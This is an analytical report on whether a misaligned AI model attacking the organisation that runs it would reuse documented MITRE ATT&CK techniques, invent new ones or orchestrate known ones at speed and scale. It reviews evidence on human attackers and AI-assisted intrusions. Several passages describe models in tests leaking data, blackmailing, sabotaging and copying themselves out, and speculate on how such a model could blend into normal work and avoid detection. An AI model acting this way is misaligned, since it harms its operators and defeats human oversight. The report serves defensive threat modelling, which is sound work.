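# Would a misaligned AI model reuse documented attack techniques or invent new ones?

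## What counts as reusing a technique and what counts as inventing one

Security teams detect intruders in computer networks largely by studying past break-ins and writing detection rules, which raise an alert when system records show a pattern seen in those break-ins. This method works against an attacker who behaves like past attackers, but it may miss one who behaves differently.

AI models now work inside many of the networks that these teams protect. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes AI systems that have moved quickly from experiments to running business processes and making decisions. The paper is about ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE, whereas this report is about attacks by AI systems. A *misaligned model* is an AI model that pursues aims its developers or operators did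 not intend and would reject. If such a model attacked the organisation running it, the existing alerts would help only so far as its actions matched something a defender had already written down.

Whether an attack counts as reusing a technique can depend on who is judging it. When an intruder enters a web server through a flaw that nobody knew about, the attack is new to the company that wrote the software but familiar to an investigator who has worked on a hundred web server break-ins.

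### The terms

Security researchers describe what attackers do at three levels of detail. A *tactic* is the attacker's immediate goal, a *technique* is a general method for reaching it, and a *procedure* is the specific way someone carried out that method. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (Rahman, Basak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the terms with password theft. Obtaining credentials is the tactic, and capturing what a user types is a technique. Installing a particular keylogger and picking the passwords out of its recordings is a procedure.

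A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software, and an *exploit* is a working method for taking advantage of it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it or has a fix. A zero-day is new by definition, but the attacker may use ordinary techniques before and after exploiting it.

### How MITRE builds ATT&CK

The best-known catalogue of attacker behaviour is ATT&CK, also by MITRE. It grew out of exercises on a live part of MITRE's corporate network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to catch them. According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), the main measure of success was "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" Answering that required a list of documented behaviour, and MITRE drew up the first version in September 2013. The public release of May 2015 had 96 techniques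 under nine tactics. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques (narrower forms of a technique) in its section on company networks and cloud services (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

An entry must be based on a real case. MITRE's *Contribute*, its guidance for people proposing additions, excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations, and behaviour known only from red teams, testers who attack an organisation at its request. The rule used to be looser. In the 2020 revision of their paper, Strom and colleagues let MITRE's staff use their discretion to include published red-team research with no known criminal use, because attackers had been known to adopt such work. Some older entries may therefore have been added before any criminal use was known, which the current rule should prevent.

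In a *control evaluation*, developers give a model a harmful aim, or tempt it towards one, to see whether safeguards would catch it. Under this rule, if a model devised a wholly new technique in such a test, ATT&CK would not include the technique until a real attacker used it.

Further delays follow a technique's use in a real attack. Somebody has to discover the intrusion and publish an account of it, and Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. According to Rahman and colleagues, MITRE's staff then find the description in the published report, rephrase it, cite the report and attribute the behaviour to a group or a piece of malware. The result is published in the next release, and MITRE's *Version History* shows a major version every April and October since late 2023. For example, a report on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government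 systems came out in April 2026, some time after the breach itself, and MITRE added the campaign in October.

When MITRE encounters new behaviour, it can create a technique, add a sub-technique under an existing one, or widen an existing entry to include it. Strom and colleagues favour widening unless the behaviour is conceptually different in how attackers carry it out or how defenders counter it. For example, SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web page, has its own name, literature and dedicated tools. They still judged it to be one variation on exploiting vulnerable software and filed it as a detail under that broader technique, because its many forms call for much the same detection and repairs. They call the whole process "as much of an art as it is a science", and one of their tests is whether defenders would group the behaviour with others.

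A "new technique" in ATT&CK's sense, then, is roughly one that defenders must handle differently. This demanding standard makes any count favour reuse. When researchers report that an attack fitted existing entries, they have shown that it resembled earlier attacks at a fairly general level, but not that the attacker copied anything. An intruder who worked out a method alone would be classified under the same entry as one who followed a manual.

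Changes in the catalogue are an equally poor measure of invention. ATT&CK added a tactic for destructive and disruptive attacks in 2019, after ransomware and disk-wiping attacks had shown that it lacked one. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) explains that the April 2026 release split the old tactic of evading defences into two, one for stealth and one for impairing the defences themselves. This change did not require any new behaviour from attackers. The October release has five more techniques than the April one, but that net figure reflects both new behaviour and editorial decisions.

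### Four levels of novelty

An attack can be new in four senses, and most disagreements about whether attackers "innovate" are easier to follow when the speaker says which one they mean.

| Level of novelty | What is new | Treatment in ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| New flaw or target | The weakness, or the system under attack | No technique of its own; at most an example under an existing technique |
| New procedure | The specific way of carrying out a known technique | A further example, once somebody has reported it |
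| New technique | The general method | A new technique or sub-technique, if MITRE decides against widening an old one |
| New orchestration | The way an attacker chooses, orders and runs many known techniques as one operation | Entries for the separate techniques; none, as of June 2026, for a model running the chain autonomously |

An attacker who breaks into a company's internet-facing server through a zero-day, a flaw the server's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed, is using an old technique on a new flaw. The technique is MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018), which covers any bug, glitch or misconfiguration in a system reachable from the internet. The entry's examples include a zero-day campaign against Versa Director servers, attacks by the hacking group Winter Vivern that used both known flaws and zero-days against webmail and other software, and two campaigns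 in which the attackers directed Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic.

The level matters in practice because different defences depend on different things staying the same. Installing the maker's updates protects against known flaws but not unknown ones. For the same technique, MITRE also recommends watching for a sequence of events around the break-in: abnormal requests, a rise in errors, a server process starting programs it normally would not, and then a connection to an outside machine. A defender using that rule might catch the use of a flaw that no one had reported.

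Orchestration is the hardest level to see in a catalogue of separate actions. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 observations of this activity, and every one fitted an ATT&CK category. The actor they rated most dangerous, which was behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The campaign stood out because an AI agent linked the stages of the intrusion and decided, as it went, what to do next and which data to collect, a role for which ATT&CK had no identifier. In October MITRE added techniques that it describes as AI-focused and AI-enabled.

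The perfect fit of all 13,873 observations deserves some suspicion, because an action outside ATT&CK's categories had little chance of being recorded. Anthropic's researchers picked accounts for which they had enough detail to map the activity onto ATT&CK, then extracted techniques from written summaries and assigned them to its categories. The finding about orchestration also needs careful interpretation. Skilled human teams have always chosen and ordered their techniques, but in this campaign a model did much of that work, which affected the campaign's speed and scale. A defender who counted techniques would have rated the campaign as unremarkable, whether it was a new kind of attack or an old kind with a new operator.

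### Ability, choice and detection

What a model could invent, what it would choose to do, and what defenders would notice are separate questions, but people often use evidence about one to argue about another.

Ability is the easiest to test. Guru and colleagues write that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, comes close to the best human researchers at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. That is strong evidence that a model can find new flaws, but it does not settle whether a model could devise a general method that no attacker has used, which is probably rarer.

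A model's skill also doesn't determine which technique it chooses. A model that can find a zero-day may still log in with a password somebody left in a shared file, because that is quicker and the job requires nothing harder. To learn what a model would choose, researchers have to study situations where it picks its own methods. Even then, its choice may depend on its goal and on what it expects defenders to monitor.

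Whether a technique is new does not determine whether it will be detected. The server example showed how a familiar rule might catch an unfamiliar flaw, but documented techniques also often go undetected. Strom and colleagues point out that ATT&CK lists looking up a computer's network settings, since intruders do it to find out where they are, but technicians do it constantly, and an alert for every instance would overwhelm analysts. Using a valid account is also a documented technique, but every employee does it each working day, so it rarely justifies an alert without further context.

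This difficulty would probably be worse with a misaligned model than with an outside attacker. ATT&CK concentrates on external adversaries, who must first get in. A model that a company has installed to maintain its software already has accounts, permissions and a reason to read files and run programs. Its first harmful steps could be documented techniques that look exactly like its normal work, so it might go unnoticed for some time without inventing anything.

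### Models acting for themselves and models that criminals direct

Most of the available records of AI in real intrusions concern people who used a model as a tool, as in the two campaigns listed under ATT&CK's entry for public-facing applications. In the Mexican case, MITRE writes that the adversary "tasked" Claude Code with exploiting a server at the federal tax authority. A person wanted the data and gave the order, whereas a misaligned model acting for itself would be pursuing its own aim without anyone having asked it to attack.

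The records are still useful evidence of ability, because a model that carried out a procedure for a criminal can carry it out. They may also reveal habits, such as which of several workable methods a model uses when its instructions leave the matter open. They are much weaker evidence of what a model would choose, because the criminal selects the victim, decides how much noise is acceptable, and often supplies the tools. Guru and colleagues report that the attackers in the 2025 espionage campaign connected Claude Code to open-source tools that security professionals use to test networks. If an intrusion with those tools resembles earlier intrusions, some of the resemblance comes from the tools and the people who chose them.

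The two kinds of attacker also have different things to lose. A criminal who loses an account can open another, but a model that its operators catch may face retraining or shutdown. A model that considered this risk might avoid methods that a criminal would use, though it might also lack the planning ability to do so. Data on the accounts that Anthropic caught and banned can't show which is true, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic failed to catch. Incidents in which AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack are closer to the case of a misaligned model, because the agent chose at least some of the methods itself.

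## Three views of what a misaligned model would do

Researchers fall roughly into three camps on how a misaligned model would attack. The reuse view is that it would use the techniques that people already use, so existing defences would still work. The departure view is that a capable model would use techniques that people have not documented. The orchestration view is that the model would use known techniques, but run them faster, against more targets and in closer coordination than a human team could.

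Hardly anyone has set out any of these views in full. Most published arguments concern related questions, such as whether programmes against disloyal staff should cover AI models, or how criminals will use AI. Some writers support more than one view, including Bruce Schneier, a computer security writer who has argued for two.

### The reuse view

Much of the support for the reuse view comes from work on *insiders*, people who misuse access an organisation has given them. In June 2026, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues argued in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that US government agencies should treat AI models as potential insiders. They wrote the memo for Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group.

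Pistillo and colleagues start from the US government's definition of insider risk, which is that someone with authorised access will use it to do damage, on purpose or by accident. Models increasingly have this access. The US Department of War has put them on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has reached more than 1.3 million users. In tests, models have also covertly reported information, blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to an established type of insider harm. For example, covertly passing on classified information could be a leak, and a model that copied itself out of an agency's systems might be committing theft. They conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from staff, though they add that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test will not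 necessarily do so in real use.

This argument is about access and harm, with little about technique. An employee and a model could leak the same file in quite different ways. The types of harm are also so broad that almost any misuse of an organisation's data would fit one of them.

Pistillo and colleagues also do not think that existing programmes would work unchanged. Most of the relevant rules define an insider as a person, so they don't cover models, and this gap could make a model riskier than a human employee. They want agencies to adapt their current practice of vetting staff before granting access and monitoring them afterwards. For models, this would mean adversarial testing followed by continuous monitoring. The general approach therefore carries over, but a detection rule written for human staff might not.

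Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer had reached a similar conclusion in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and point out that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They also think the basic principles of protection would still apply. However, they expect AI insiders to be harder to find than human ones, because a model can take in more information and spot patterns in it better, which would help it learn to avoid detection.

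A little evidence suggests that experience with human insiders does transfer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison between British guidance on human insiders and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The comparison showed that the safety case had left out the possibility that a model might influence employees or give an outside attacker access to the company's systems.

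*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the comparison with human insiders "precise" because the most dangerous insiders sincerely hold a slightly wrong version of their organisation's goals. They seem loyal, pass audits and do useful work. The survey also warns that existing catalogues organised by type of attack tend to misclassify a misaligned model, since there is no outside adversary. In June 2026, Google DeepMind adapted ATT&CK to cover hypothetical rogue agents (Kahn, *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, 2026).

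Two security companies come closer to a claim about technique. In CRN's *How Autonomous AI Cyberattacks Will Transform Security*, Jason Martin, who co-founded the identity security company Permiso, argues that autonomous attacks will have to exploit identities and privileges because nearly all attacks today do. Splunk's *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics* goes further, suggesting that AI agents would be easier to predict than people because their training and goals push them into regular patterns. Both companies sell the kind of defences these arguments favour, so they have a commercial interest in making them.

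The strongest version of the reuse view combines three points. A model learned about hacking largely from what people have written about it. In the networks where it would operate, any intruder usually reaches valuable data through accounts and permissions. And the model would have little reason to spend effort on new techniques while known ones still worked.

### The departure view

Schneier (2021) took the opposite view early on in *The Coming AI Hackers*, writing that "AIs don't solve problems like humans do." He argues that an AI system considers more solutions, and more types of solution, than a person would, because it lacks the human limit on how many things one mind can hold at once. His best-known example comes from AlphaGo, a program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 and made a move that Schneier says no human would have chosen.

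He also describes *reward hacking*, in which an AI system reaches its goal in a way its designers did not intend. One programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, and rewarded it for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors on the back. It learned this without being shown how and without any intent to deceive. A misaligned model might break a security rule in an equally unforeseen way, because doing so was possible and achieved its goal.

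In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), a shorter version of the essay, Schneier qualified the argument by saying that an AI system can invent a new hack only if it has machine-readable rules, a defined goal, and feedback on its performance. Most human institutions are too ambiguous to meet these conditions. Computer networks meet them better, since a login either works or fails and the intruder finds out at once.

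A harder problem is that his examples come mainly from systems that learned by trial and error in games and simulations. Language models learn first from human writing, so they may stay closer to human methods. But the two kinds of learning can be combined. AlphaGo started with records of human games, then moved beyond human play by playing against itself.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that attacks by AI agents are likely to be significantly harder to detect than conventional ones, in a May report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argue that detection depends on repetition. Human intruders develop habits that analysts can learn to recognise. A conventional worm, a program that spreads by itself, behaves the same way on every machine, so a single rule can stop all its copies. An agent that worked out each step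 afresh might have neither weakness. They expect agents to vary their code, tactics and behaviour, and to attempt "novel operations that have no prior equivalent". They acknowledge that early research has found recognisable traces of agents, but expect such traces to be harder to establish and shorter-lived.

Their clearest example is a piece of malware, documented by Google in 2025, that prompted a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. This procedure is new, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the general technique, malware altering its own code, is old. The case supports their prediction of constant variation much better than the prediction of operations without precedent.

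*A Manifesto for Post-AI Security*, an undated essay on Luigi Di Biasi's website that discusses events of April 2026, argues that threat models across the field, including ATT&CK, assume attackers with limited time, skill, attention and money. Many defences work by making an attack slow or expensive enough that a person gives up or goes elsewhere. An AI agent doesn't get tired or bored, so these defences may not stop it. The essay acknowledges that computing power, tools, access and safeguards would still limit an agent, and that much of the older reasoning still applies.

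Its main evidence of new ability is Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview, working under human direction, found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Human experts had evidently missed a great deal, but the model found new flaws rather than new techniques.

AI safety writers often make a more general argument by comparison with chess. An amateur playing a grandmaster can be sure of losing but cannot predict which moves will decide the game. Similarly, defenders could not list in advance the methods of a model much more capable than they are. But those methods need not be new. Grandmasters usually open with moves that other players have studied for decades, and they still win. A model could likewise surprise defenders by choosing well among documented techniques.

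### The orchestration view

Anthropic's analysis of banned accounts comes closest to the orchestration view, because its most dangerous case used a fairly ordinary set of techniques. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the company's shorter account, attributes that danger to *scaffolding*, the software that attackers build around a model so that it can link the stages of an attack with little human help. As more people use AI for advanced steps, Anthropic expects the list of techniques an attacker uses to become a weaker indicator of how dangerous the attacker is, and thinks scaffolding will remain the better one. Guru and colleagues are therefore developing ways to detect patterns that don't fit neatly into ATT&CK, such as long chains of steps that a model carries out autonomously.

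In these cases people built the scaffolding, whereas a misaligned model would have to build its own or repurpose that of the company using it. Repurposing seems quite realistic, since a company that uses an agent for complicated work has already given it tools and the means to carry out long tasks.

In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) give a general argument for why orchestration matters. An AI agent that excels in just one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication is useful to an attacker, even if it is no better than a skilled human overall. For instance, an agent could look for flaws during an operation, whereas human attackers may need to find them months in advance. Defenders would then lose time they have always relied on, even if every step the agent took was familiar. Adkins, Evron and Schneier describe their forecasts as speculation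 and acknowledge that attacks may not develop as they fear.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, combines parts of this view with the reuse view. He told Kahn that his team borrows heavily from existing work on malicious employees, but also that "AI is systematically different from humans". The first differences Kahn describes are speed and scale.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain how scale alone could cause trouble. Sophisticated attacks have been rare because they take up the time of skilled people, so security teams can investigate a few alerts closely and handle the rest by routine. If agents made sophisticated attacks common, the teams could no longer investigate each one closely. An operation could also run on models from several companies, so that each company saw only a fragment of it. The attackers who broke into Mexican government systems,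 for example, used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

In the espionage campaign of 2025, the model sent requests faster than any human operator could have. Speed and scale are conspicuous, so a misaligned model that wanted to stay in place inside a company might instead work slowly and on one network. Its orchestration would then look much less unusual, and the orchestration view would add less to the reuse view.

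### Where the views part

The three views give different answers to four questions that evidence can address.

| Question | Reuse view | Departure view | Orchestration view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do human attackers reuse techniques? | Mostly because those techniques work on most networks, which would be equally true for a model | Mostly because new ones cost people too much time and skill, which would matter less to a model | Because they work; human limits explain only the slow pace and small number of targets |
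| Do models' attempts follow their training data? | Closely, even when familiar methods fail | Loosely, especially when familiar methods fail | Closely in each step, loosely in how the steps fit together |
| Does greater ability bring new techniques? | No; better models use known techniques more reliably | Yes; the share of undocumented techniques rises | No; better models run longer and wider operations with known techniques |
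| Does new orchestration defeat detection? | Rarely; rules for the separate steps still raise alerts | Sometimes, but new techniques are the greater danger | Often; alerts arrive too late, in too great a number, or in too many places |

The reuse view would be weaker if human attackers turned to new techniques whenever research became cheaper. If they kept to old techniques even when they had plenty of money and skill, the departure view would lose one of its main arguments, because cheap AI labour would be removing a constraint that had never mattered much.

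Tests of the link with training data are most informative when the familiar methods do not work. All three views predict that a model may take an easy, well-known route if one is open. When every such route is closed, the reuse view predicts that the model will try variations on known techniques or stop, while the departure view predicts that it will sometimes find a general method nobody has documented.

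If better models find more zero-days, that would not favour any of the three views, since all three allow for new flaws. The departure view also requires new techniques. It is hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that a model which reused old techniques was not yet capable enough. To be testable, it has to predict that when researchers give successive models the same task, the later ones will use techniques outside the catalogue more often. The reuse view is also hard to refute, since a sufficiently broad category will fit almost any behaviour. Its supporters should have to show that the existing rule for detecting a technique would have caught the model, not just that the technique's label fits.

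Ordinary detection rules could well catch autonomous operations about as often as human ones, which would weaken the orchestration view. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' chances of success, because an attacker who has to try repeatedly at each layer of defence gives the defender repeated chances to notice. An agent that makes thousands of attempts may therefore be detected early, though it may instead overwhelm the analysts.

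## How often human attackers use known techniques

Studies of past intrusions agree that human attackers mostly reuse their own and each other's techniques. A short list of techniques accounts for most of what investigators record, and skilled groups more often get in through deceptive emails or published flaws than through zero-days. This is consistent with the view that a misaligned model would reuse documented techniques. However, much of the evidence comes from records in which a new technique was unlikely to appear. How often attackers innovate also depends on what counts as new, since new flaws and new malware are common but new general methods seem to be rare.

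### A short list of techniques

Rahman and colleagues studied 667 of the threat reports that ATT&CK cites, published between 2008 and 2022. Security companies write these reports after analysing an intrusion or a piece of malware. At the time of the study, ATT&CK listed 594 techniques and sub-techniques. The researchers kept the reports that described real attacks step by step. They merged those that named the same group or malware and came out within two months of each other, assuming they covered the same attack. They then counted each technique once per report.

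The reports contained 10,370 mentions of techniques, with a median of 13 per report. Sixty techniques, a tenth of the catalogue, made up 66.2% of the mentions. Rahman and colleagues classed 19 techniques as "prevalent" because they were either very common and steady or rising, or moderately common and rising. Those 19 made up 37.3% of the mentions. For example, 46% of the reports described attackers looking up details of a computer's hardware and operating system, and 45% described them disguising files. The catalogue also includes 142 techniques that did not appear in any report.

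Rahman and colleagues also tested for trends between 2018 and 2022 and found no decline in any of the 60 common techniques. Only 27 of the 594 techniques became more frequent, and 21 of those were still rare. Seven of the 21 were ways of evading defences, which suggests that attackers changed how they hid more than they changed the rest of their work.

The remaining third of the mentions was spread over 392 other techniques, about nine mentions each. An attack with 13 recorded techniques would therefore include, on average, four or five from outside the common 60. A defender who watched only for the common ones would miss those four or five, but would still have eight or nine chances to notice the attack.

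Attackers also repeat some combinations of techniques. In *Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Rahman and Williams (2022) looked at the techniques that ATT&CK attributes to 115 groups and 484 pieces of malware. They used association rule mining, which searches for rules of the form "an attacker who used technique A probably used technique B". Running commands through a system's own command interpreter and bringing in tools from outside each paired with a particularly large number of other techniques. Attackers also tended to look up information about a system before deciding what to do next.

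In the later study, Rahman and colleagues applied the method to their 667 reports. They started with 13,622 rules that each held in at least four reports, and discarded those with a weak or statistically insignificant correlation. That left 425 recurring pairs. This matters for the orchestration view because it suggests that human attackers reuse some of their planning as well as the separate techniques. But one of the three main reasons pairs recurred was that the two techniques overlap in practice, so a single action can receive both labels. A pair is also a very small part of an operation, so two intrusions could share many pairs and still differ a good deal overall.

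Detections from security products are also concentrated in a few techniques. *Key Results*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, covers 1.6 million *sightings*, which are detections that security companies labelled with an ATT&CK technique. The 15 most common techniques made up 82% of sightings between August 2021 and September 2023, down from 90% in the centre's previous analysis. This share is not comparable with Rahman's, because one very active piece of malware could produce thousands of sightings, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted a technique once however often the attacker used it.

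Seven of the 15 techniques on the earlier list dropped out of the later one, including the top technique, scheduling a program to run automatically. A short list dominated both times, but a defender who had prepared only for the first list would have been poorly prepared for the second.

Attackers replace their tools faster than their techniques. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Google's incident investigators, the use of command interpreters was the most common technique for the fifth year in a row, appearing in 45.9% of cases. Google also began tracking 714 new families of malware in 2025. Beacon, a tool that appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021, appeared in only 2% in 2025. A rule for detecting Beacon's code would have lost most of its value over those four years, but a rule for detecting suspicious use of command interpreters might have stayed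 useful.

### Known flaws and new ones

Reuse can be measured more exactly for software flaws than for techniques, because each published flaw has an identifying number and a publication date. Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, used these records to study *advanced persistent threats*, the security industry's term for skilled groups, often backed by states, that choose their targets deliberately and keep attacking them. Of all human attackers, these groups would be the most likely to rely on new flaws.

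The researchers built a dataset by hand from more than 500 reports and blog posts, covering 352 campaigns by 86 groups from 2008 to January 2020. Two of them independently recorded the date of each campaign, the flaws it exploited and how the attackers got in, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a flaw as known if it was already in the US National Vulnerability Database when the attackers used it.

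| What the campaign exploited | Campaigns | Share of all 352 |
|---|---|---|
| No software flaw, as far as the reports show | 190 | 54% |
| Only flaws that were already published | 119 | 34% |
| At least one flaw that was not yet published | 43 | 12% |

Most of the 190 campaigns that did not exploit a flaw used *spear phishing*, in which the attacker writes a deceptive message for a particular victim. The figure of 190 is probably somewhat too high, because the reports did not establish how the attackers got in for up to 38 of these campaigns, and some of those may have exploited an unidentified flaw. If all 38 were excluded, the numbers of campaigns that did and did not exploit a flaw would be roughly equal.

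*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023) reports from the same data that 77% of campaigns relied on at least one already published flaw. This must mean 77% of the 162 campaigns that used any flaw, since those make up less than half of the dataset. That would be about 125 campaigns (the 119 in the table and a few that combined published and unpublished flaws), or about 35% of all 352.

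Counting flaws instead of campaigns makes attackers look considerably more inventive. The groups exploited 118 different flaws, and about 40% of these were first used before publication. This is compatible with the campaign count because a few groups were the first to use many of the new flaws, and many other groups reused them later. About 35% of the groups used flaws that also appeared in other groups' campaigns, often months after the first use. One flaw in ten had its first recorded use more than a year after publication.

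Di Tizio and colleagues calculated what share of the campaigns against five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, a company would have been vulnerable to. Under the most favourable assumptions, a company that installed every update on the day of its release would have been vulnerable to 22% of them. If it took a month to test each update first, it would have been vulnerable to between 58% and 64%, mostly because of flaws that already had a fix.

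Exploited vulnerabilities account for a larger share of breaches in more recent figures. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which announced the annual study of data breaches by the American telecoms company Verizon, reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. This was the first time in the study's 19 years that vulnerabilities had overtaken stolen credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that exploitation was up from 20% in the previous edition, while the abuse of credentials fell from 22% to 13%. Mandiant found that exploitation was the entry point in 32% of the 2025 cases in which it could tell how the intruder got in.

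These proportions depend on whose cases are counted. In the security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), which covers its own caseload, attackers most often got in through a valid account without a second login check (43.9% of incidents). Exploited flaws accounted for 24.6%.

Attackers who shift from buying stolen passwords to exploiting unpatched servers are moving from one long-documented technique to another. Verizon's announcement does not separate known flaws from zero-days, but the data on patching suggest that known ones were plentiful. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that the organisations in the study had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those under active attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one was 43 days. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, before AI-assisted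 research into vulnerabilities took off, so they mostly involved attackers working without that help.

Zero-days are a small and fairly stable part of what attackers use. Google's annual review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021, higher than in earlier years.

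Even a small number of zero-days can have a large effect. The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations, in business software made by SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, had all started as zero-days. They spread much as Di Tizio's older data would suggest. At least four groups had probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released a fix in April 2025, and Google tracked six more groups that used it afterwards, by which time the flaw was publicly known.

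Zero-days are often previously undiscovered instances of familiar types of flaws. Charrier and colleagues attribute about 35% of the 2025 zero-days to errors in how programs handle memory, which programmers have made for decades. Others came from simple failures to check what a user had typed.

Phone and browser makers have put a lot of work into security, and Charrier and colleagues describe how attackers have responded. Some linked three or more flaws to get access that once took fewer, while others settled for less access. In 2025, attackers who broke out of a browser's *sandbox*, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the device, used flaws in the operating system or the hardware rather than in the sandbox itself. Most of the novelty was in the flaws and targets, but Charrier and colleagues also credit spyware vendors with "novel techniques" for getting past newer protections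 on phones. Well-funded attackers do sometimes invent methods when they have to, which gives the departure view some support.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The main weakness of Rahman's study as evidence for the reuse view is that it counted only techniques listed in ATT&CK. All 667 reports were ones MITRE had cited in ATT&CK, and Rahman and colleagues also took the list of techniques in each report from there. If an attacker invented a method in 2015 and MITRE later added it, the study would count its first use as another mention of a listed technique. The study shows that attackers use some listed techniques much more than others, but it can't show how often they use unlisted ones.

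The sightings data have a similar problem, because software produced most of the labels and can label only what it has been configured to recognise. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense warns in its *Introduction* to the data that apparent changes in technique may be changes in what defenders can detect. In its *Additional Analysis*, the Center reports that nearly 80% of the data had no human check and that it could not tell whether sudden jumps came from new attacks or from adjusted detection tools. Some of the turnover in the top 15 is also doubtful, because MITRE merged and redefined some techniques between the two analyses.

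The kind of source also affects how varied attackers appear. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 industry sources and found that 36% of ATT&CK's techniques appeared in none of them. Companies that investigate incidents or manage other firms' security reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on automated data or public information. Some of the concentration in the automated counts therefore probably comes from how the data were collected.

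#### Attacks that nobody found

All of these studies leave out undiscovered attacks. If inventive attackers are better at avoiding discovery, the records will make attackers in general look less inventive than they are. Massacci and Di Tizio raise this objection themselves, citing security researcher Richard Clayton, who said that such data may reflect dim attackers who were caught while smart ones got through.

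They accept the point for any single moment but not for a whole decade. They argue that even smart attackers are eventually noticed, if not caught, and cite Stuxnet and SolarWinds, two highly skilled operations that ended up in the news. They conclude that ten years of reports can give a reasonably accurate picture.

The reply counters the idea that skilled attackers stay hidden forever. It doesn't establish what share of skilled operations are discovered, because undiscovered ones can't serve as examples. It is also weaker for recent years, because some intrusions take more than a year to find. About 6% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had gone unnoticed for that long, and this figure excludes intrusions that nobody has found.

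Investigators may also find an intruder but never learn how the intrusion began, as happened in some of the campaigns Di Tizio studied. Charrier and colleagues note that most routers and security appliances cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. They identified 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was probably higher. The count of new flaws is therefore a minimum, and it is least reliable for the equipment that spies currently prefer.

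#### Broad categories

The use of command interpreters ranks first, which Mandiant considers unsurprising because most systems come with an interpreter and attackers can use it at nearly every stage. A category this broad can hide original work. An intruder could write a completely new program and run it through an interpreter, and the attack would still count as a use of the most common technique.

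Labelling also involves judgement. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives the example of an intruder who uses a valid account to run a program through a command tool. One analyst might record the use of the tool and another the use of the account. Either way, the action gets an existing label, which leaves out anything unusual about it.

Still, broad categories probably don't explain all of the repetition, because some of it remains at a finer level of detail. Rahman and colleagues read ATT&CK's descriptions of how attackers had carried out the 19 prevalent techniques, and labeled what the attackers did and which system features they misused. Five kinds of action, such as disguising code and deleting traces, made up 81% of the 1,898 action labels, and five kinds of system feature made up 98.4% of the 1,372 feature labels. The sightings data also suggest repetition at a finer level,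 since they included 86% of the main techniques but only a few of the sub-techniques under each one.

This is some, but not very strong, evidence that attackers repeat procedures as well as techniques. MITRE's descriptions are short summaries of much longer reports, and summaries are most likely to omit the details that would make a procedure original.

The evidence on flaws avoids this problem because researchers can check whether a flaw was in the database on the day of the attack, without judging how similar two flaws are. Di Tizio's result is therefore stronger evidence of reuse by skilled attackers, although it covers only one of the four levels of novelty and its data stop in early 2020.

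### Operations that were new

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was new at more levels than almost any other known operation. Di Tizio and colleagues cite it as a famous example of an attack that used several flaws before they were published. But some of its methods were already old. It spread partly on removable drives, a technique that still ranked twelfth in the sightings data more than ten years later.

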